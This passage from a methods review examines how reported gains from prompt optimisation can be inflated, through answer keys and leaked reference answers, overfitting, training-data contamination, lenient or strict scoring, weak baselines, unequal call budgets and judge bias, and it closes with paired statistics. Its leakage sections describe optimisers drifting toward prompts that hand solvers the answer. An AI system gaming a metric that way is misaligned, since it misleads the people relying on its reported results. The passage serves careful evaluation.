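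The evidence that the key earned nothing is weaker. Lumer and colleagues ran both prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should help most, and found a gain of 0.090. They argue that this is indistinguishable from the test gain of 0.079 and far below 0.202. But 24 questions give an imprecise estimate. In the main test, the reported effect size of 0.247 is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains on individual tasks, which makes that standard deviation about 0.32. If it was the same on the training questions, then

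standard error = 0.32 / √24 ≈ 0.065

and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.22. It includes zero, 0.079 and 0.202, so this comparison can't rule out a substantial benefit from the key.

The number of correct answers is separate and more direct evidence for their claim. The agent answered 22 of the 24 training questions correctly (about 92%) under both prompts, so the answer key did not raise its score. The score had little room to rise, because the agent could already find nearly all the answers in the articles. An answer key might help much more with a model that had no other way to look things up.

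Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions on the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with answers in the key and 0.154 on the others. They interpret the smaller gain as slight harm from the extra text, but with 48 questions in each group and the same spread as before, a difference of 0.083 could easily be chance.

Finally, they deleted the key from the winning prompt, along with two citation examples that contained answers, and ran the shortened prompt on 100 test tasks. The original prompt averaged 0.684, the shortened one 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767. The shortened prompt kept 0.047 of the 0.083 gain, or 57%. That percentage is very uncertain, because the interval for the 0.047 runs from −0.011 to 0.106 and the interval for the remaining 0.036 from −0.021 to 0.096.

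If the deleted text did help on these new topics, it can't have been by supplying answers. Its entries may have worked as demonstrations, since each paired a question with an answer and a source. The paper calls the shortened prompt "hand-written", but its rules came from the optimiser's search, so we can't tell from the result whether a person would have thought of them.

### Guidelines that give the answer away

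An optimiser can also learn to leak without copying any particular answer into its prompt. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, wanted guidelines that would help people write more complete requests. They simulated the process as follows:

1. A writer model receives a guideline, a vague request and the correct reference answer, and writes a fuller prompt.
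2. A solver model answers that prompt without seeing the reference answer.
3. GEPA revises the guideline according to how well the solver did.

The reference answer stands in for what a real user would know, such as the numbers in a maths problem. But the easiest way for the writer to help the solver is to pass on the answer. Without restrictions, the optimiser gradually moved towards guidelines that made the writer do this. On programming tasks, one guideline required the prompt to describe the reference program's loop bounds and comparison operators.

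To stop this, Richter and colleagues built a detector. It breaks the prompt, the reference answer and the original request into overlapping strings of six characters, giving three sets P, A and Q, and calculates

leakage = |(P ∩ A) \ Q| / |A \ Q|

Leakage is the share of the answer's strings, excluding those already in the request, that also appear in the prompt. If an answer has 200 such strings and the prompt contains 80 of them, the leakage is 0.40. The limit ranged from 0.25 for programming to 0.45 for GSM8K and was set so that about 99% of properly written prompts would pass. The writer had up to eight attempts to stay below the limit. If they all failed, the solver received the original vague request.

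This measure can miss a leaked answer when the worked solution is long. A prompt that gives away only the final number contains a tiny share of the solution's strings, so it easily passes. Richter and colleagues therefore also rejected prompts with phrases such as "the correct answer is". On the medical questions, this raised the share of rejected prompts from 6.7% to 18.0%, measured before any optimisation. The model writing the prompts had already been told not to include or hint at the answer, so that instruction was not enough to prevent leaks.

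Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses paraphrase, so they also asked another model to reconstruct the reference answer from each prompt. It did no better with the guided prompts than with properly written ones on maths and medical questions, but it did better on programming, which they attribute to incomplete task descriptions in the benchmark. For example, one task is to write a function that checks whether a string is an integer, but the tests also require a special result for an empty string, which is not in the description.

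They report no evidence of leaked answers in the final guidelines, but the printed guidelines are less reassuring. The writer of a programming prompt must still describe "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". The writer of a medical prompt must include supporting details from the reference answer, including typical links between a disease and its complications, so that the intended option is unambiguous. A patient would know their symptoms but not necessarily which disease they point to.

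The test scores have a related problem, because the writer could see the reference answers to the test questions too. For GSM8K questions with all context removed, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 1.1% with the original request, 8.9% with an unguided writer and 90.6% with the optimised guideline. The unguided writer had the same reference answers but was told to ignore them unless the guideline explicitly asked for them. Much of the 81.7-point difference may therefore come from permission to use the answers. On programming tasks, the guided prompts scored 87.6%, higher than the 77.0% for the benchmark's own full descriptions. The guided prompts may have described the tasks better, leaked solutions or done both.

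Richter and colleagues call these results an upper bound. They also gave the guideline to the solver, which could then ask a simulated user for missing details. After ten turns, this improved results by about 14 points on GSM8K and 33 on programming. The simulated user still had the reference answer but was instructed to refuse any question that would reveal it.

### Overfitted prompts

A prompt can fit its training examples too closely without containing leaked answers. An optimiser may add narrow rules that help with a few training questions but are useless or harmful elsewhere. These rules usually lower the test score, whereas leaked answers raise it.

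Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this prompt distributional overfitting. It occurs when optimisation reduces errors on the training questions but widens the gap between those errors and the errors on a changed version of the task. For a task about counting objects, a broad rule would be to list every item before counting. A narrow one would be to count tomatoes as vegetables. They express the problem as

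inefficiency = length of the prompt · (1 − average breadth of its rules)

where breadth runs from 0 to 1, so long prompts full of narrow rules do worst. Fu and colleagues use this as a guide and never calculate it, because there is no direct way to measure how broadly a rule applies.

The experiments optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also moved prompts from GSM8K to two other arithmetic benchmarks. Across four models and six tests, plain chain-of-thought prompting beat prompts from the optimiser TextGrad in 14 of 24 comparisons, with three ties. One small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, scored 57.0% on five-object deduction puzzles with the plain prompt and 46.1% with the optimised ones. However, the optimiser had tuned its prompts on a different model from the four tested, so some of the loss may come from the change of model.

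Training set size and prompt length both seem to matter. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. *SAGE* (2026) reports that its own optimiser's prompt for labelling financial data grew to about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and did poorly on the test set. The optimiser's instructions were to keep every existing rule and add specific new ones, which would make such growth likely. On tasks that involved using apps, the same optimiser found shorter prompts than its rivals did.

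A validation set catches some of these failures. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimiser added mathematical advice that raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but the validation score fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%. But validation alone isn't always enough. When Lumer and colleagues gave their optimiser a single overall score instead of separate comments on each kind of citation fault, its prompts scored 0.040 higher on validation and 0.021 lower on new topics. Each of these two figures is an average of only two searches.

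### Answers in the training data

The model may also have memorised test answers during training. This can raise its benchmark score without raising the gain from a new prompt, because the baseline and new prompts are run on the same model. If the model gives a memorised answer under both prompts, that question adds nothing to the gain. Memorisation produces a false gain when the new prompt triggers more memorised answers than the baseline does, for instance because it resembles the benchmark's published format. It can also hide a real gain by raising the baseline score so high that there is little left to improve.

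Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish test data contamination, where the training text includes the test questions with their answers, from task contamination, where it includes other examples of the same task. Task contamination makes the label "zero-shot" misleading, because the model has already been trained on examples of the task. Comparing zero-shot and few-shot prompts on such a model would then understate how much a model can learn from demonstrations.

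They looked for contamination in 12 models in four ways:

- They searched the training data for examples of the task.
- They asked the model to produce training examples.
- They checked whether its answers matched the dataset's word for word.
- They compared its scores on datasets released before and after the collection of its training data.

Finding a task example in the training data is strong evidence of contamination, but failing to find one means little because the same example may appear in another format. Asking the model to produce examples is less reliable than Li and Flanigan suggest, because they did not require an exact match and a capable model could invent a plausible example. Comparing results on older and newer datasets can detect contamination that the other methods miss, but newer datasets may also differ in other ways.

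Li and Flanigan found that models were much more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common label on datasets that already existed when developers collected the models' training data. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, the models rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin. To check whether the newer tasks were simply harder, Li and Flanigan looked at models fine-tuned on each task and found no trend in accuracy over time. But they had only four newer datasets for each of the later GPT-3 models, which is a small basis for a broad conclusion.

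Li and Flanigan's clearest case is Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Some models reproduced queries exactly without being given the table names, which they could hardly have guessed. Across the models, the number of exact matches correlated with accuracy at 0.88. (The paper's figure gives 0.88 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation about 0.94.) More capable models may remember more and also write better queries, so Li and Flanigan leave open how much of the accuracy came from memory.

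### What word matching misses

Developers usually look for contamination by searching training documents for word sequences that also appear in benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared sequences of eight units of text, which found contamination in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. The report notes that this search can't find paraphrased or translated questions, so the rate covers only close copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) says that solution fragments, online discussions and synthetic data can still point to an answer after developers have removed the question.

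Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's public training data for semantic duplicates, which are items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. For example, two programs may both flatten a nested list, one by calling itself and the other by keeping a stack of unfinished lists. They share little text, but learning either one is enough to solve the problem.

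A program found likely matches by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and a language model then judged them. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. Even so, it found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

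Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half with duplicates and the half without. Accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points when only four in 10,000 training items were duplicates, which they estimated to be the natural rate. Training on items that were only similar in topic barely changed the score.

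Keeping exact questions apart in a split therefore doesn't guarantee a clean test, because training on one half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other. But the MuSR duplicates were synthetic, and the search found no natural ones for that benchmark in Olmo 3's data. The effect was smaller on MBPP, where semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 points on unseen questions and 2 on seen ones.

Finding contamination doesn't show how much it inflated a score. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models, searched the pretraining data by word matching and the fine-tuning data by meaning. On most benchmarks, decontamination changed the scores only slightly and did not consistently lower them. The search by meaning did not cover the pretraining data, so paraphrased questions there could have been missed.

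## Scoring rules, weak baselines and unequal budgets

Even when no answers leak, a score can rise without the answers improving. The argument's third premise, that both prompts had the same scoring and resources, is meant to rule this out. The premise fails if the scorer misreads more answers under the old prompt, if the old prompt was needlessly poor, or if the new method gets more attempts at each question.

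### Correct answers that the scorer cannot read

In the library example, the strict scoring program accepts only a bare department name. Suppose the model replies "This letter should go to the Buildings department" under the old prompt and just "Buildings" under the new one, whose demonstrations all end in a bare name. The program marks only the second reply correct, although both name the right department.

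Let u be the share of answers that the scorer can't read under a prompt, and a the share of those answers that are in fact correct. Then

false gain = u_old · a_old − u_new · a_new

Suppose the scorer can't read 8% of the answers under the old prompt but can read all of them under the new one. With 200 letters, that is 16 answers. If 12 of the 16 are correct, the false gain is 0.08 × 0.75, or 6 percentage points, which is the library's entire gain. If all 16 are correct, it is 8 points.

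Scoring faults have produced false gains. The first version of *PlotPick* (2026), a study of reading numbers off charts, reported that a detailed prompt raised scores by 1 to 3 points. With corrected scoring, the detailed prompt scored 0.5 points lower on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 points lower on Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of the scorer alone by applying three extraction rules to the same saved answers from the small model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 GSM8K questions. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4% accuracy, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

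A scorer must match the answer to the reference as well as find it in the response. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They compared a rule-based scorer with a model judge that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On maths, Llama 3 70B scored 30.4 points lower with the rule-based scorer than with the judge, and 29.0 of those points were lost because the rule-based scorer couldn't find the answer. On questions about a passage, Gemma 3 27B followed the format but still scored 28.7 points lower, because wordy answers often failed to match the reference. A prompt that only made its answers shorter could therefore have produced a large gain.

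Many models now follow formats well. In *ABCD* (2026), about 98% of outputs from most models had the requested form. But harder formats still cause problems, even for frontier models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, better answer parsing raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. Strict scoring may also have hidden a benefit of chain-of-thought prompts, which lowered the competing teams' scores on average, partly because the written reasoning made answers harder to extract.

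### Rescoring both conditions

The control is to save all the answers and rescore both conditions with a tolerant scorer, which accepts a correct answer in any reasonable form. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a scorer that uses a language model to extract the chosen option from each response and falls back on pattern-matching rules when the model finds none. It extracted a valid answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses. Researchers should still check such a scorer against a sample labelled by people who don't know which prompt produced each answer.

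A quicker check is to compare accuracy among only the answers that the original scorer could parse. This can mislead, because the unparseable answers are seldom a random sample. The table shows two versions of the library's results. In both, the strict scorer parsed 184 answers under the old prompt and marked 140 correct, and parsed all 200 under the new prompt and marked 152 correct.

| The 16 unreadable answers | Old prompt, strict scorer | Old prompt, parseable answers only | Old prompt, tolerant scorer | New prompt | True gain |
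|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 correct, 4 wrong | 70.0% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 0 points |
| All wrong | 70.0% | 76.1% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 6 points |

Accuracy among parseable answers correctly shows that the gain in the first row was false, but it hides a real gain in the second. Perhaps the model in the second row hedged between two departments on the 16 hardest letters, and the new prompt helped it to decide. The strict scores are the same in both rows, so someone has to read the 16 answers to tell the two cases apart.

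Unparseable answers are common enough to matter. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about medical images, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses as unparseable. Many were hedges such as "cannot determine", refusals or off-topic remarks. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the unparseable answers included contradictory results and endlessly repeated characters. The paper treats these as genuine model failures but excludes them from its accuracy calculation. Excluding failures favours whichever prompt causes more of them, so an answer that even a tolerant scorer can't parse should normally count as wrong.

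### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues found that accuracy varied much less across their 12 prompt templates when a model judged the answers, and argued that rigid scoring explains much of the apparent effect of wording. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. The templates differed in wording, option labels and reply format. One required "I have chosen option" and a letter, while another just ended with "Response:".

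Comparing option probabilities at a fixed position works badly if the model would normally begin its reply with another word. In an extreme case that Verma found on MMLU, three ways of scoring a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave between 75.2% and 77.2%, but reading the answer letter's probability at the first position of a chat reply gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A similar comparison on Mistral 7B found a gap of only 1.6 points, so a correction measured on one model does not carry over to another.

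Rule-based scoring can work well if the rules are good. For MATH, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognised equivalent expressions, and model rankings were as stable across templates as with the judge (an average correlation of 0.96 for both). For questions about stories, they counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The judge also helped with an older model, Llama 2 7B, reducing the standard deviation across templates from 0.141 to 0.018.

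Their multiple-choice comparison changed both the answer format and the scorer, so some of the added stability may come from letting the model write freely. Rescoring a fixed set of saved answers would have isolated the scorer's effect.

Later studies suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves and let 13 models answer freely. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its accuracy on the original wording, even though the scorer treated equivalent numbers as equal. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of this drop, since human checks gave 92–98% agreement across the datasets. In *Text2NGAC* (2026), which extracts access rules from written policies, scoring accounted for roughly half of one system's performance loss under rewording.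 In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) found that instructions and option symbols had large effects on responses to personality questionnaires, but they used token probabilities, the kind of measure that Hua and colleagues criticised.

The judge may also be sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges the same items under two wordings of the judging instruction. They also repeated each wording unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself anyway. Beyond that noise, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true.

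Hua and colleagues used one fixed judging prompt for each benchmark and gave the judge the correct answer to compare with, whereas the judges in *JudgeSense* had no correct answer. The *JudgeSense* results therefore do not refute Hua and colleagues' findings, and are a stronger warning for tasks that have no answer key.

### Baselines that are easy to beat

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, deliberately used bad baseline prompts. The ESPO optimiser sorts all the training errors into a few patterns, writes candidate prompts in four different ways, and picks the one that wins most often across repeated resamples of the validation items. Liu and colleagues argue that well-written starting prompts leave too little room to tell optimisers apart, so they tried a small pool of weak prompts and started every optimiser from the one with the lowest validation score. The prompt for sorting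 tweets by sentiment told the model to lean towards "negative", and another prompt told it to refuse to answer.

With these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 31.1% over seven benchmarks. ESPO raised this to 74.7%, a gain of 43.6 points, but GEPA reached 70.9% from the same start. The fair measure of ESPO's advantage is its 3.8-point lead over GEPA, and that lead was measured on recovery from a bad prompt. The difference might be smaller with a competent starting prompt.

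A scoring artefact can make a weak baseline look even weaker. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B scored 15.0% with its starting prompt, 35.4% after GEPA and 91.4% after ESPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch in output format, so ESPO probably achieved much of its 76-point gain by putting answers in a format the scorer could parse. GSM8K also accounts for most of ESPO's average lead over GEPA on this model, which falls from 9.6 points across all seven benchmarks to 1.9 when GSM8K is excluded.

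Baselines can also be weak by accident. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five demonstrations in five different orders and tested each order on 1,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, and the original order scored lowest. A researcher who used that order for the baseline and any other for the new method would have found a gain of at least 12 points from the order alone.

A few-shot method can also easily beat a zero-shot baseline, which is another reason to match the demonstrations. More generally, a new method should have to beat a prompt that a competent person would write given the same task information and answer format.

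### Extra attempts and the majority vote

Some prompting methods call the model many times for each question. In multi-agent debate, for example, several copies of a model each answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own over multiple rounds. Comparing debate with a single answer doesn't show whether any gain comes from the debate itself or from the extra attempts.

The standard equal-cost baseline is self-consistency, or majority voting over repeated samples. The researcher runs the ordinary prompt several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and takes the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. With five independent samples, the probability that at least three are right is

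10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Voting has added 8 points without a new prompting method. It lowers accuracy on questions where the model is usually wrong, so it helps overall only if the right answer is the most common one on enough questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) states that the paper that introduced self-consistency reported a gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K.

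*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on this basis, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with at most 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Six agents debating for three rounds used 18 calls. Reflexion, in which a model reviews its failures and tries again, used 19 calls for ten attempts and nine reviews. With equal budgets, self-consistency regularly beat both methods on four of five benchmarks and matched them on the fifth.

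Some prompting methods still beat voting on an equal budget. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did far better on a number puzzle called Game of 24 with Tree of Thoughts, which explores and discards partial solutions, than with any amount of voting they tried. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did worse than voting. They conclude that the method needs a strong model, so an equal-budget result from one model may not hold for another.

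*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debate among five agents with a majority vote over their first answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer averaged 62.0% over seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 69.9% and the vote 72.4%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. The vote also used fewer calls, since debate starts with the same five answers and then adds more. But the vote's lead on Qwen depends on simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the same form of debate 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, debate is ahead by an average of 0.2 points.

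Choi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of debate, an agent's expected confidence in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Agents in this model count one another's answers but do not weigh their arguments. Real debate could therefore help if sound arguments persuade more often than bad ones.

Later evidence mostly favours voting over debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, with three agents debating for three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but these advantages disappeared when the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports a counterexample in inferring unstated product attributes. With ten GPT-4o calls each, a debate between two agents over five rounds scored 87.9% and voting scored 86.7%. However, debates with more agents and only two rounds scored between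 85.2% and 86.8%.

Methods that make the same number of calls can still use different numbers of tokens, because agents in a debate reread a growing transcript. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer to count all input and output tokens. Another option is to compare monetary cost, which is the input tokens times their price plus the output tokens times theirs. Users may care more about one measure than another, but anyone who claims that budgets are equal should specify the measure used.

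The limit on output length affects accuracy even for a single call. When Verma allowed Qwen3-8B 256 tokens per GSM8K answer, the limit cut off 59% of answers and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.2%. Under the lower limit, a prompt asking for brief working could beat one asking for full working just because the model had room to finish. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes raising a limit from 350 to 1,024 tokens on one benchmark because the smaller limit caused severe formatting failures. Both prompts in a comparison need a limit high enough for the model to finish almost every answer.

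### Filler text of the same length

A new prompt may also help because it is longer, or because it makes the model write more before answering. Each extra token gives the model another step of computation, regardless of its content. A filler control tests for this by replacing the added text with meaningless text of the same length.

The library's staff would test the effect of prompt length by padding the old instruction with neutral text, such as the library's opening hours, until it has as many tokens as the new one. They would test the effect of output length by replacing the list of facts before each answer with an equal number of dots, then having the model name the department. If the filler version scores as well as the new prompt, the content of the instruction or the list did not produce the gain. If it scores no better than the old prompt, length alone does not explain the gain.

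The comparison should still include the unpadded prompt, because filler can lower scores. Suppose the old prompt scores 70%, the padded version 66% and the new prompt 76%. The padding has hurt performance, so the 10-point difference between the padded and new prompts overstates what the new instruction adds. Testing several kinds of filler helps show whether the result depends on the text chosen.

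Wang, Min and colleagues tested demonstrations with irrelevant reasoning, which come close to a control for output length. The model did worse on GSM8K with these than with demonstrations that gave only answers, so longer output alone was not enough to produce the gain from chain-of-thought. The control is imperfect, though, because irrelevant reasoning can also mislead a model.

### When another model is the judge

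Essays, summaries and advice often have no reference answer, so researchers use a second model to choose the better response. A prompt can then score higher by producing responses that match the judge model's preferences. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier findings that judge models favour the first response shown and that length also affects their choices. In the human votes that supplied some of the *JudgeSense* items, annotators chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. Longer responses may often be better, but an instruction to "explain in detail" could raise scores through length alone.

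Judge models might also give higher scores to their own style of writing, or to responses from their own developer's models. A fixed bias towards a developer doesn't affect the comparison when one model answers under both prompts, but a bias towards a style will inflate the gain if the new prompt moves the responses towards that style. This is more likely when the same judge scored the candidate prompts during optimisation, because the search will have selected prompts whose responses that judge scores highly.

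Researchers can control for a judge's position bias by showing it each pair of responses in both orders. They can control for length bias by comparing only responses of similar length, or by asking for the same length under both prompts. To check whether a result depends on the particular judge, they can rescore the saved responses with a judge model from another developer.

When Hua and colleagues tried a second judge on ARC-Challenge, where the correct answers are known, average scores from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed by less than one point for all seven models. Agreement is harder to interpret when there is no answer key, partly because judges use rating scales differently. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), OpenAI's open models spread their ratings of maths solutions across a scale from 1 to 10, while Qwen judges put most of theirs near 10. Scores from a judge that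 gives nearly everything top marks have little room to rise, so researchers should check whether both judges prefer the same prompt rather than compare the size of the gain each one reports.

Two model judges that agree may be making the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. A second model judge is therefore no substitute for people grading a sample of the responses without knowing which prompt produced each one.

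## Chance, selection and question-by-question comparison

Even with fair scoring, equal budgets and no leaked answers, a new prompt can score higher by luck. The argument's fourth premise is that chance and selection did not cause the rise. Chance affects scores because a test has a limited number of questions and a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Selection affects them when researchers try several prompts and report the best one. Both effects are easier to measure with matched test items, where the model answers the same questions under every condition.

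### Recovered questions, lost questions and churn

As before, the gain is (R − G)/n, where R is the number of questions recovered, G is the number lost and n is the total number of questions. The net change is R − G, and the churn is R + G, the number of questions whose result changed. In the library example, the gain of 6 points is a net change of 12 letters out of 200. It could come from 16 recovered letters and 4 lost ones, a churn of 20, or from 36 recovered and 24 lost, a churn of 60.

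The two cases differ in how strong the evidence is. The standard error of a gain is the typical amount by which it would vary if researchers drew a new set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two ways to calculate it:

unpaired standard error = √[(Var(new) + Var(old)) / n]

paired standard error = √[(Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 · Cov(new, old)) / n]

Var is the variance of the scores on individual questions. Cov, the covariance, is positive when both prompts tend to succeed on the same questions, which is usual because some questions are harder than others. Pairing removes this shared difficulty from the calculation. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the paired formula becomes

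paired standard error = √[(churn / n − gain²) / n]

The library's unpaired standard error is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval (the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −2.7 to 14.7 points. The paired interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points with a churn of 20, and from −1.5 to 13.5 with a churn of 60. The overall scores are 70% and 76% in both cases, so a paper that reports only those scores doesn't give readers enough information to judge the gain.

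### McNemar's exact test

If neither prompt is better, each changed question is as likely to be a recovery as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With D = R + G,

p = 2 · Σ C(D, i) / 2^D, for i from 0 to the smaller of R and G

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from D. If R and G are equal, p is 1. Questions with the same result under both prompts play no part.

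Mitra and Mahmud's study of prompt optimisation, published in October 2026, supplies the counts for nine comparisons. With GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench, the optimised prompt recovered 12 questions and lost 2. The sum is 1 + 14 + 91 = 106 out of 16,384 possible sequences, and doubling it gives p = 0.013. The same calculation for all nine gives:

| Benchmark and model | Test questions | Recovered | Lost | Gain in points | p |
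|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | 26.3 | 0.002 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | 23.8 | 0.013 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | 10.5 | 0.34 |
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.75 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1 |
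| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −3.3 | 1 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, but only two of the increases are hard to attribute to chance. On MMLU with GPT-4o mini, 31 answers went from wrong to right and 23 went from right to wrong, a net gain of eight questions. In 54 coin tosses, heads and tails would often differ by at least that much.

Running nine tests also makes a false positive more likely. If no prompt had any effect, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 could be as high as 37%. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After correction, the PUPA result is still significant (p = 0.018), but the IFBench result is not (p = 0.10).

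The exact test is somewhat too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. At a 5% threshold, the rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For IFBench, the mid-p value is 0.007, or 0.059 after Holm's correction, so that gain remains borderline.

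### Churn without a new prompt

Some results change even when the prompt doesn't. Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench questions with GPT-4o mini, and one result changed. In their main run with that model, ten results changed after they edited the prompt, so most of those changes probably came from the edit. On the 30 AIME problems, an unchanged prompt yielded four correct answers in the first run and three in the second, so a difference of one problem between two prompts is not evidence that either is better.

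The average gain fell from 7.9 points on the validation questions to 5.2 on the test, which is 66% of the validation gain. (The paper also prints 61%, which does not match its averages.) The drop varied between benchmarks. On MMLU the gain shrank only from 2.9 points to 2.6, while the average on the other benchmarks fell from 15.0 points to 8.9. The optimiser had used the validation questions as feedback for its rewrites and, in most runs, to pick the winner, so the drop combines overfitting with luck in the selection.

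A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out leakage. In the side experiment where Mitra and Mahmud gave their optimiser the test questions as feedback, the score rose from 44 to 61 out of 64. The score was 47 when they withheld the questions. McNemar's test would give the gain from 44 to 61 a p-value of at most 0.0005.

### The best of several equal prompts

Suppose an optimiser writes k prompts that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and scores each on the same n validation questions. Some will score higher by luck, and the optimiser returns the highest. On average, that prompt will appear better than the baseline by about

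(s / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between a prompt and the baseline, and ln is the natural logarithm. The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a GEPA search on HotpotQA. GEPA scored nine candidates on 100 validation questions, and s was 0.181, so the bias is 0.0181 × 2.10 = 0.038, or 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt led by only 1.3 points on the validation questions and scored 0.8 points below the baseline on the test questions.

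The formula assumes that each prompt's luck is independent of the others' and normally distributed with the same spread. It is also an approximation for large k. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that √(2 ln k) is 1.67 for four prompts, whereas the exact multiplier is 1.03. For nine prompts the exact multiplier is about 1.49, which lowers the estimated gain from 3.8 points to 2.7. Giummarra and colleagues also simulated the search by randomly flipping the signs of the actual differences. The best of nine prompts gained a median of 2.6 points, and more than 4.6 points in one simulation in twenty.

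Independence is the least realistic assumption, because rewrites of one prompt resemble one another and are all compared with the same baseline. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 44–60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the individual candidate. If the same held for the HotpotQA search, the bias would be closer to 2 points. The formula is therefore useful for spotting gains that are too small to trust, but a gain larger than its estimate still needs a separate test.

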